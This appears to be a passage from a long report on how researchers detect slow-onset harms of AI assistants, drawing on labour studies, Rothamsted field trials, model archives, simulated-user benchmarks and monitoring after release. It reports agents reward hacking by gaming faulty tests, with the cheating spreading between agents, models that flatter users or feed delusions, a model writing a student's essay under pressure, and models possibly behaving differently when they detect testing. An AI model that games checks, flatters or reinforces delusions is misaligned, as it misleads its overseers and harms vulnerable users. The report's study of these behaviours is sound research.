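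Levanon also argues that a temporary disturbance should fade, yet the gap between employment and its trend keeps widening. That counts against a one-off correction. But if employment stays flat while the trend line rises by 1.9% a year, the gap widens by more than 600,000 jobs every year. Anything that kept hiring slow would have this effect, whether AI, expensive borrowing or work moving abroad.

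AI is a poor explanation for the start of the decline. Axios reports that employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, before companies could have reorganised much work around it. AI may have later replaced the original causes, but a single national data series can't show whether or when that happened.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Economists can get something closer to a control group by comparing occupations. They rate each occupation's exposure by how many of its tasks AI can do or is already used for, then check whether employment has changed more in the more exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did this with records from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed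 ones. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline.

In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated the figure to 19%. Other data show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI. It also finds that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

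Critics accept that young people in these fields are struggling but dispute the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis that AI is the cause flawed. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a central concern is that exposed occupations also tend to be more sensitive to the state of the economy. If so, a rise in interest rates would produce the same pattern. That review also cites a difference-in-differences study in which Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI adoption was not the main driver of falling early-career employment in Denmark.

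Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. The pattern also remains when they control for interest rates and remote work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*. This answer is reasonable but not decisive, because companies that want to save money often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, which hurts young workers first in any slowdown.

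The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* acknowledges that the pattern it reports is weaker after controlling for education and weaker in national surveys than in the ADP records. Some of the groups were also already diverging before generative AI appeared, a warning sign that something else may have contributed to the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now describe their findings as early indicators rather than causal estimates.

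A relative decline in employment can also mislead about how many people lack work. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed occupations and 1,000 in others. If 50 who would have joined the first group take jobs in the second, the groups become 950 and 1,050. The first has declined by 9.5% relative to the second, even though all 2,000 people have jobs. This is another form of spillover, and the comparison counts each move twice because it shrinks one group and enlarges the other.

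*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses US national survey data to compare young with older workers, in exposed and other occupations, before and after AI spread. It finds that young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell in relative terms. But their actual employment in those jobs rose by an estimated 0.2% to 3.6%, depending on the measure of exposure, with a margin of error of more than 8 points either way. Their relative unemployment didn't change noticeably. The data were too weak to rule out interest rates as the cause of the relative decline in employment.

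On this evidence, AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but nobody yet knows how much of the decline it explains. Economists could narrow the range by studying occupations that are sensitive to interest rates but hardly exposed to AI. If entry-level hiring fell there too, borrowing costs would be the better explanation. A government could also offer subsidised AI tools and training to small firms in randomly chosen towns, then count how many young people find work across each town. A town-wide count would capture jobs lost at one firm and gained at another in the same town, but not jobs that moved to another town.

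## How can a study last when the AI keeps changing?

A comparison group can protect a study against changes in the economy or in people's lives, but the AI changes too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists retirement dates for Claude models, shows that Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 13 months and Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12. If each model lasted 13 months, a five-year study would go through five. Participants who always used the newest version would go through many more, because Anthropic released five versions of Sonnet between May 2025 and September 2026. A harm found at the end could come from any of these models or from something they had in common.

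Some changes don't involve a new version. In interviews for *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), experts described AI systems that change by accident, through updates, or because their designers made them learn from use. The paper also gives the example of Instacart, a grocery delivery service that used software to suggest replacements for sold-out products. The software's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020 because the pandemic had changed what people bought. Chatbots also adapt to their users, so two people assigned to the same chatbot may in effect have different ones after hundreds of exchanges (*The User-In-Context Framework*, 2026).

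### Choosing what to study

Researchers need to decide before they start which part of the AI has to stay the same.

| Subject of the study | What stays the same | What the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| One version | The model, its instructions and its settings | A product that may no longer exist when the study ends |
| A feature, such as memory or flattery | The difference between people who have the feature and people who don't | Later versions in which the feature works in a similar way |
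| Access to AI | Who can use AI | The mixture of products people used in those years |

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) is an example of the first kind. Over four weeks, its participants talked to a companion built on GPT-4.1. OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 14 January 2027, after which other researchers may be unable to repeat the study exactly.

Studies of access answer the broadest question, but their results are hard to act on. The effects of a harmful version in the second year and a helpful one in the fourth could cancel out. If a study did find harm, developers wouldn't know what to fix.

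For most slow-onset harms, a feature is probably the best thing to study, because it can outlast any one version and developers can change it. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) similarly recommends that researchers studying health apps test a principle instead of a fixed app, and write down in advance what may change. The paper argues that researchers otherwise have three unattractive options when an app needs improving during a trial: they can leave its faults in place, change it without telling anyone, or report the change and face the question of what they are testing.

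Their example is an app that encourages exercise through goals, monitoring and feedback. Users might type in their exercise in the first version, choose it from a list in the next, and have the phone detect it in a third. All three methods provide monitoring, so the trial could continue. But automatic detection might stop people from noticing their own habits, and noticing them may have been what made the app work.

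A trial of flattery would have a similar problem. Suppose the flattering chatbot agrees with 80% of users' mistaken claims in the first year and the neutral one with 30%. After two updates the figures are 50% and 40%, so the difference has shrunk from 50 points to 10. If the effect on users also shrinks, they may have become used to flattery, or they may be getting less of it. Researchers therefore have to measure how flattering each chatbot is again after every update.

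### What Rothamsted changed

The scientists at Rothamsted have had this problem for much longer. They have replaced horses with tractors and scythes with combine harvesters, and have added chalk where the soil turned acid. Poulton and colleagues argue that long trials have to change to stay useful, but warn against altering one to answer a question that a short trial could settle. Poulton (1996) explains in *Management and modification procedures for long-term field experiments* that a committee decides on proposed changes, so that no individual can damage an experiment for the sake of one project.

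In the 1960s Rothamsted switched the cereals on all its long-term trials to short-strawed varieties. Staff now often replace the variety after four or five years. All the treatments on Broadbalk get the new wheat at the same time, so the comparison between fertilisers remains fair, though its result can change. The short-strawed wheat raised yields mainly on the well-fertilised strips, so fertiliser made a bigger difference than before.

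An AI study could likewise move all its groups to a new version on the same day. The comparison between people with and without a feature would stay fair, but trends over time would be hard to interpret. Poulton and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own trials at Rothamsted. Average temperatures there in 2013–2022 were more than 1.5 °C above the long-term average, but the researchers can't isolate the effect on wheat and barley because the varieties changed and air pollution rose and then fell over the same period. In the AI study, researchers could still estimate the effect of memory but couldn't tell whether a general decline came from five years of AI use or from the newer versions.

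Keeping everything the same doesn't guarantee an answer either. Before 1968, researchers at Rothamsted grew the same wheat varieties for many years, hoping to relate yield to rainfall, but Poulton describes the attempt as unsuccessful.

### Old and new treatments side by side

Staff also divide plots so that an old treatment can continue beside a new one. From 1852, Lawes and Gilbert spread 35 tonnes of manure per hectare every year on one part of a barley trial. After 20 years, they stopped manuring half of that part. More than 20 years later, the land they had stopped manuring yielded about half as much as the land they still manured, but more than twice as much as land that had never been manured.

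In 2001 their successors began spreading manure on new plots in the same trial. Yields there rose clearly within two or three years, probably because manure supplies nitrogen. But after more than 16 years, yields were still about 10% lower than on land manured since 1852. Poulton and colleagues think the rest of the benefit comes from better soil structure, which takes much longer to develop. The old and new plots had the same weather, barley and yearly dose of manure, so researchers could compare them to separate the fast effect from the slow one.

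Researchers could separate the fast and slow effects of an AI assistant in the same way.

1. They recruit everyone at the start and randomly choose who gets the assistant in the first year and who gets it in the fourth.
2. In the fourth year, both groups use the same version.
3. Any remaining difference between them comes from the three earlier years of use, not from the latest update.

Google made a similar comparison between people who had seen extra ads for months and people seeing them for the first time. The AI study works only if the late group has actually used much less AI in the meantime.

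Poulton advises making plots as large as possible so that later scientists can divide them. Groups of people also need to be large enough to divide. In the earlier example, a twelve-month trial needs 1,090 people per group, so researchers would have to keep 2,180 in each group to split it once and still have enough people in each half.

### Overlapping releases

A new way of measuring can also create a false trend. On Park Grass, staff dried the first cut of grass and weighed it as hay until 1959, when they switched to a machine that cuts the grass for weighing while it is still green. Haymaking always loses some of the crop, so without a correction, yields would have seemed to rise. Staff compared the two methods in 1959 and again from 1992 to 1994, and they use the resulting conversion factor to compare yields from before and after the change.

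Researchers could run two versions of an assistant side by side for the same reason. Suppose an insurer's clerks miss 10% of planted mistakes in January. In the autumn, the insurer updates the assistant for a randomly chosen half of the clerks. In December, clerks with the new version miss 15% and those with the old version miss 12%. The update accounts for three of the five points. The other two come from something else that changed during the year, perhaps how careful the clerks are. If all the clerks had switched at once, researchers could not have separated the update's effect from the other changes.

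Each correction has its own error. If the standard error is one point for each update, the combined standard error is two points after four updates, so small changes become hard to see.

AI companies usually leave enough time for an overlap between old and new models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models. Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor were both available through Anthropic's API for more than eight months. Consumer apps can drop a model sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available through its API, so researchers who need an overlap would do better to build their own app on the API.

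### Frozen versions

A frozen version is a copy of an AI model that researchers keep unchanged so they can compare later results with earlier ones. They can make their own copy if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Otherwise they depend on the developer. Researchers also have to preserve the instructions, filters and settings around the model. For example, a recent update to Anthropic's developer interface removed three settings that control how random the answers are. A test that relies on those settings would have to change even if the model stayed the same.

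Researchers could let participants use current versions of the AI and bring them back once a year for an hour's work with a frozen version. If participants had to use the frozen version for all five years, they would be stuck with faults that the developer had fixed elsewhere, and many would leave the study or secretly use something newer. If the tasks in the yearly sessions are equally difficult, a change in the results points to a change in the people. Researchers would still need a control group, because people also change as they get older and more experienced.

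### Asking the same questions every week

Researchers can track changes in the AI by asking it the same questions repeatedly. In August 2026, Metaxa and Engler called for a permanent system to do this in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They want researchers to put a wide range of questions to many language models every day or week and keep the answers. Models change without notice and most answers disappear, so nobody can find out what a model would have told voters last year. Their proposal is about politics, but the same method could track how models flatter users or advise lonely people.

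Metaxa helped build an early example, AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Every two weeks, it asks language models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records how often they refuse. It uses a fixed version of each page so that changes to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had not announced any change, and GPT-5 showed no similar rise. Each topic has only about ten pages, so the increase represents only about four more refusals.

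Asking each question once is also unreliable, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused to repeat a page on anti-abortion movements, but it then refused 75 of 100 further requests. Metaxa and Engler therefore recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. If a model refuses a question half the time, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a sudden jump but not a slow drift.

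To detect a slow drift, researchers need to average over many questions. Asking 300 questions 20 times each, or 6,000 queries a week, would give a margin of error of at most about 1.3 percentage points for the average refusal rate. Repeating all of AI Watchman's pages 20 times would take more than 62,000 queries per model, and a single round of its language-model tests already takes about ten days. Metaxa and Engler say cost is the most immediate obstacle and call for shared infrastructure. They also want legal protection for researchers, in case AI companies sue to discourage this work.

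Developers could train their models on the fixed questions if these are published, so researchers should keep some of them secret. An assistant on a new test account also won't behave like one that has two years of memories about its user, so researchers could create test accounts with invented histories and use the same histories to test each new version.

### When the grader changes

Many studies collect too many conversations for people to read, so researchers have another AI model grade them. Developers retire grading models too, and OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service, including its graders, to close on 30 November 2026. A new grader may be stricter than the old one and make a chatbot seem to have changed when it hasn't.

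Researchers can recalibrate by having the old and new graders score the same few hundred conversations. Suppose the new grader gives flattery scores of 20, 55 and 90 to conversations that the old one scored at 20, 50 and 80. The average difference is 5 points, but subtracting 5 from every new score would make mild flattery look too low and strong flattery too high. The researchers need a conversion that adjusts scores by different amounts along the scale. People should also grade a sample, because both models could make the same mistake.

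If researchers have kept all the old conversations, they can score them again with the new grader. Rothamsted did the equivalent with its stored soil, measuring carbon and nitrogen again when better methods became available.

### The value of old samples

Rothamsted Research's archive holds more than 300,000 samples, according to *About the Long Term Experiments*. Lawes and Gilbert began storing crops, soils, fertilisers and manures because they expected chemistry to improve. They could not have foreseen all the uses. In this century, scientists tested diseased potatoes stored since the 1870s and found DNA from the organism that causes potato blight. Poulton considers such an archive as important as the experiments.

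The most consequential use began with a vegetable trial at Woburn in 1942, when importing fertiliser had become difficult. Researchers compared sewage sludge, compost and other manures, spreading them for more than 20 years and measuring the after-effects until 1973. In the 1970s the British government decided to stop the wholesale dumping of sewage in the sea and let farmers use it once it had been treated. Factory waste went into the same sewers, so people worried that heavy metals would get into food.

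Woburn had land that had received sludge decades earlier, and it had stored samples of the sludge, soil and crops. Researchers analysed the samples and planted the land again. The crops had taken up very little metal, but about 80% of the metal from the sludge was still in the topsoil. There it had done serious damage by wiping out the soil bacteria that clover depends on to take nitrogen from the air. Later work identified zinc as the cause, at concentrations below the legal limit. After what Poulton and colleagues call "considerable discussion and argument", Britain lowered the limit for zinc in soil. The findings also helped in drafting European law.

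The stored samples showed how much metal had gone into the soil, but researchers discovered the damage by growing clover on the old plots. Similarly, an archive of AI models and conversations could show what people had been exposed to, but researchers would still have to follow those people over time to find out whether they had been harmed.

### What an AI archive would hold

| Item | What researchers could do with it later |
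|---|---|
| Model weights and the software to run them | Test an old version for a harm that nobody had thought of |
| System prompts (the developer's standing instructions), filters and settings | Reproduce the product people used, not just the model inside it |
| Release dates for every version and feature | Work out what each person was exposed to, and when |
| Test questions with complete answers | Grade old and new versions by the same standard |
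| Conversations, with the users' consent | Look for early signs in people who later came to harm |

Release dates are the easiest item to record and are useful even without the others. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matches reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app available when each was posted. It doesn't follow individuals, so it can show that reviews changed after an update but not whether the same users were affected.

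Developers are the obvious custodians of the weights, because the weights are commercially valuable and could be dangerous if misused. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out the risk in that time limit and suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic closes.

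A company can keep a model's weights without giving researchers access to the model. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model stops researchers from using it in ongoing and comparative studies. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models, because the cost rises with each model the company keeps running. OpenAI tells developers that some may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown.

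量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes one GPT-4o admirer's proposal that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights but not its training data or methods. Anyone could then keep a frozen version, but OpenAI could never withdraw it if it proved harmful. A cheaper compromise would be for developers to run old models for a few weeks each year and let approved researchers test them.

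### Private conversations

A university or national archive could hold the conversations, so that no company would control the evidence about its own product. But people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, and removing their names may not hide who they are. They also write about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part in the study.

Consent is the first safeguard. After their five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues told participants its purpose and let them have all their data permanently deleted, including the conversations. In a five-year study, researchers should probably ask for consent again every year, because participants can't know at the start what they will end up discussing. Deletion can bias the results if the people with the worst experiences are the most likely to ask for it. Researchers could ask people who request deletion for permission to keep a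 few scores without the text.

Access rules would also help. Anyone who wants samples from Rothamsted must first discuss the project with a scientist there. A conversation archive could be stricter and never release the text. Researchers would send in their grading program, and the archive would run it and return only averages for large groups. New grading programs could then score old conversations without anyone outside the archive reading them.

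None of this removes the risk of a leak or a court order. The archive should therefore collect conversations only from a few thousand volunteers and delete them on a set date. Choosing that date is difficult, because a harm that takes ten years to appear can't be traced through conversations deleted after five. The test questions and the models' answers contain no private information, so the archive could keep those indefinitely.

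## Can slow harms be found before release?

An archive helps researchers explain harms that have already happened, but developers would rather find harms before anyone is exposed to them. They can run a year's worth of conversations with a language model in an afternoon. Whether this is equivalent to testing a year of use depends on what has to change before the harm appears.

| What changes | What drives the change | Can a test speed it up? |
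|---|---|---|
| An assistant's memory of its user fills up | Number of conversations | Yes |
| AI systems copy one another's bad habits | Rounds of work | Yes |
| Someone loses a skill | Months without practice | No |
| Friends drift apart | Months of little contact | No |

Developers can test an assistant with a simulated user, a language model that plays someone with a history, and observe how the assistant treats that character over many conversations. The simulated user stands in for a real person because developers can't make a real person's skills or friendships fade faster.

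### Sixty conversations with an invented person

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how an assistant supports people after a mental health crisis.

1. Twenty-two people donated chatbot histories covering at least six months, and a language model summarised what each had talked about.
2. The researchers varied tone and knowledge of health to turn the 22 histories into 1,584 characters.
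3. Each character had 60 conversations with an assistant that stored dated memories. Halfway through, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Other runs had no crisis.
4. An automated grader judged whether the assistant's advice suited the character's stage of recovery.

In conversations about the crisis, 7.4% of the advice came too early, such as long-term plans for someone who still needed immediate help. In calm stretches of the same simulations, 2.3% did. A grader who saw only one reply could easily miss the bad timing, because the same advice might be right a week later.

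The study ran 14,256 simulations, but they all came from 22 people, so Min and colleagues averaged the results for each person before comparing them. They also decided in advance how the characters would fare. When a character returned to the crisis, the script had a 50% chance of showing recovery and a 20% chance of showing no progress. The study therefore measured how the assistant responded to characters who were recovering or stuck, not whether it helped or harmed them.

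### Delusion and dependence

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for replies that might feed a delusion or make someone dependent. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or relying on the chatbot emotionally. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user had drawn out a clear failure. Another model scored every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

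Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

The rise within conversations may not be due to length itself, because the simulated users were instructed to provoke failures and may have pushed harder each time. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, the researchers replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 with a safer one and continued both versions of the conversation. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower in the edited version. This suggests that one bad reply makes later ones slightly worse, although the grader could see the edited reply, which may have influenced its scores.

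Twenty-seven clinicians also rated some of the replies, giving 488 ratings. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated grader's, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The grader agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but clinicians agreed only moderately about what was concerning.

Ten turns fit in one sitting, so they don't test long exposure. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) compresses even more into its 12-turn scenarios, which go from loneliness to acting on a delusion. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) spreads a similar decline over 30 messages, one for each day. An isolated, sleepless man starts by asking about online privacy and ends with psychotic beliefs. The researchers sent this script to 15 models, and four trained raters judged when each model began to treat the man's ideas as possible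 signs of illness.

Five models did so within 14 days, six only from day 21 onwards, and four never did. A 20-message test would not have distinguished the six late models from the four that never did so. But the messages also became more alarming, so the six late models may have reacted to what the man wrote that day rather than to the pattern over weeks. Researchers could check by sending each model the later messages without the earlier ones.

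Early recognition isn't always better, either. On day 3, when the man had mentioned only a bad night and thoughts of being watched, Claude Haiku 4.5 advised him to stop talking to it and seek help. Sterna and colleagues consider that premature. Their script also stayed the same whatever the models replied, so it couldn't show whether good advice would have helped.

### ImpactBench

Some benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, score behaviours that researchers suspect of causing harm later. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a simulated user first thanks the chatbot a little too warmly and eventually treats it as one of the most important relationships in their life. The benchmark measures whether the chatbot encourages this.

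*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, covers far more behaviours. The team began with a two-day workshop and then invited experts to submit criteria. Contributors had to define what they wanted to measure, cite evidence that it matters to people's lives, and supply examples of good and bad replies. The team also adapted existing benchmarks. It used a language model to turn all this material into draft criteria, which experts on the team revised, merged or removed.

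The result was 809 criteria, 460 for helpful behaviours and 349 for harmful ones. Each criterion has three scenarios, all with a teenage and an adult version. Running these on ten models produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, and a language model judged whether the behaviour occurred in each.

| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |
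| Learning and skill | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |

One conversation illustrates the poor result for learning. A simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student pressed, it wrote the whole essay and described it as "ready to paste in". The simulated users were told to keep pressing, so these percentages don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

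Some criteria may also be faulty. No model ever avoided the harmful behaviours in one set of criteria about intruding on users' planning, and the researchers want to recheck those criteria before blaming the models. Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the 809 criteria. The automated judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, but on four criteria that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time.

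The scores are surrogates for outcomes in people, and nobody has yet checked them against those outcomes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass a test of supporting independence without making its users more independent, and that short conversations can't represent dependency or loss of skill. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, for example, a benchmark that penalised warmth could have ranked all five versions correctly by warmth, yet warmth had no measurable effect on people's health. To test ImpactBench, researchers could randomly assign people to models with high and low scores and compare how the users fare.

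### When one agent learns from another

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies increasingly run many agents together. Developers can test how these agents affect one another without simulating people, because they can use the same agents that will later do the work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was wrong. Agents could honestly fail that test, report it, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass, which their instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

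Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Every network included one agent planted to cheat and 64 planted to be honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. Where they posted warnings, it was 12% in that same round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer who tested the agent 256 times on its own would have missed this spread.

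The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the influence of neighbours, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt those around it. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had. But other experiments changed only what the agents saw, and seeing a single cheat marked as accepted raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. The result doesn't apply to every model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. All the agents in the networks also used the same model.

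It is also unclear how long the habit lasts. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit seems to depend on what remains in the agent's context, so developers should test agents with records as long as the ones they will have in deployment. Five rounds are too few to show what happens over months.

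### Where simulated people go wrong

Simulated users can behave in ways no real person would. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then apparently kept chatting from the ambulance and the hospital. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such problems grow as a simulation gets longer, because the simulated person's life can develop in more ways.

Min and colleagues asked reviewers to judge messages without telling them that some were real. The reviewers found 87.9% of the simulated messages true to the character, almost the same as the 88.0% for messages the donors had written. However, a series of individually believable messages may not form a believable record of a whole year.

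Stereotypes are harder to spot because they can seem realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) cites research by Angelina Wang and colleagues on how language models misrepresent social groups and make their members seem too alike. If every simulated 75-year-old widower is lonely and bad with computers, an assistant could pass the test and still treat most real widowers badly.

A simulation also can't reveal a harm that is missing from both its script and the model's training data. A 1942 simulation of Woburn's sewage sludge, for instance, would probably not have included the damage to soil bacteria.

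The models under test may also behave differently if they notice that the user isn't real, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues couldn't rule this out. *SimAI* (2026) tested three models with 42 simulated vulnerable users, but it leaves open whether its findings would hold with real people or with experts playing the users.

### Lessons from accelerated ageing

Engineers have a similar problem with parts that should last ten years. They often heat the parts to make them age faster. If a chemical reaction causes the failure, the Arrhenius equation gives the speed-up:

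speed-up = exp[(*E* ÷ *k*) × (1/*T*ᵤ − 1/*T*ₜ)]

*E* is the energy needed to start the reaction, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and *T*ᵤ and *T*ₜ are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvin. With an *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C. Six weeks in the oven can therefore simulate nearly nine years of use.

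Testing a chip's lifespan in an oven works only if heat speeds up the same process that would destroy the chip in normal use. If the oven is hot enough to melt the solder, the chip fails for a reason that no customer would encounter. If damp would have corroded the chip, a dry oven won't reveal the problem. Engineers therefore cut open the parts that failed in the test and compare them with parts that failed in use.

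A pushy simulated user is also a form of stress. It is a fair test if real users eventually push in the same way, as students with deadlines probably do, but not if the failure requires tactics that only a tester would use. Compressing human volunteers' use into less time has the same limitation. Someone who uses a chatbot for 20 minutes a day spends 20 hours on it in two months. Fitting those hours into one weekend would mostly measure tiredness, because harms such as losing touch with friends take longer than two days to develop.

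Researchers could compare failed test conversations with those of people who came to harm, but they have had little material for this so far. *DelusionEval* (2026) reviews earlier simulated tests of delusion and finds that none used real conversations between people and chatbots.

### Ranking versions and choosing outcomes

A test can show which of two versions of an assistant behaves worse under the same pressure, even if it can't predict how much harm either will do. Developers need to use the same simulated users and grader for both. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of Anthropic's models to play the users and grade the replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9. That is still better than GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because GPT-5's came from the original set-up.

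Rankings also depend on how developers combine the results. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked second of the ten models in ImpactBench at avoiding harmful behaviour when every conversation counted equally, but fourth when every contributing benchmark counted equally. A developer who cares about one harm should compare versions on the criteria for that harm and ignore the overall score.

The tests can also help researchers choose the main outcome of a later study. Suppose a new version of an assistant writes students' essays twice as often as the old one but otherwise behaves the same. Researchers could then make unaided exam results their main outcome and recruit enough students to detect a small drop. They should still measure a few outcomes the tests gave no reason to suspect, such as sleep or time spent with friends.

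## What do companies and regulators watch after release?

Once an assistant is in use, its developer can study what millions of real users type instead of inventing users. Companies also receive complaints, outside groups collect incident reports, and several laws now require some monitoring after release. Most of these arrangements are meant to catch dangerous replies or faulty systems. To detect slow-onset harms, they would need data on how people fare, a comparison group and long follow-up, and most lack at least two of these.

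### Sorting conversations in private

Companies want to know how people use their assistants without having employees read private conversations. Anthropic has a tool called Clio that uses language models to read them instead. *Who's in Charge?* applied this approach to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

1. A small, cheap model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests.
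2. A stronger model rated each remaining conversation on several scales with four levels, from none to severe.
3. The same model wrote a short description of what the user and Claude had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone word for word.

The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

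These rates are per conversation, not per user. If severe cases were spread randomly across users, someone who had five conversations a day would have a 75% chance of at least one in a year. They almost certainly aren't, because they are more common in personal conversations and among people in distress. But privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether many users had one such conversation or a few users had hundreds. They also couldn't see changes that develop across conversations, such as a user going from asking for advice in January to asking to be told what to do by December.

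The word "potential" is needed because a conversation may not show what the user did next. For example, Claude may write a break-up message that the user never sends. Sometimes users did return to the same conversation and express regret about sending one. The researchers found signs that a false belief had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these figures a lower bound, since a person who ends a friendship on Claude's advice may never mention it again.

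The researchers compared the ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also exceed 95% on any sample in which fewer than 5% of conversations were severe.

The paper excludes most loss of skill from its definition of disempowerment, counting it only when the skill is essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. The low rates therefore don't rule out cases like the clerk who stops noticing mistakes.

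### A rising trend with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People talked to Claude about personal matters more often, but that explains only part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rates kept climbing for months instead of jumping on the release date, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude or follow its advice, which would be a slow effect of repeated use.

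The trend may instead reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are worrying and 500 are complaints about bad code. If a better model halves the complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.7% although nothing has happened to the users. The researchers raise this possibility and don't attribute the trend to any one cause. They could narrow down the causes by following the same consenting accounts from their first month, which would at least keep the group of people the same.

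Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, including when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that monitored only satisfaction would have counted these conversations as successes.

### The same people every week, or different ones?

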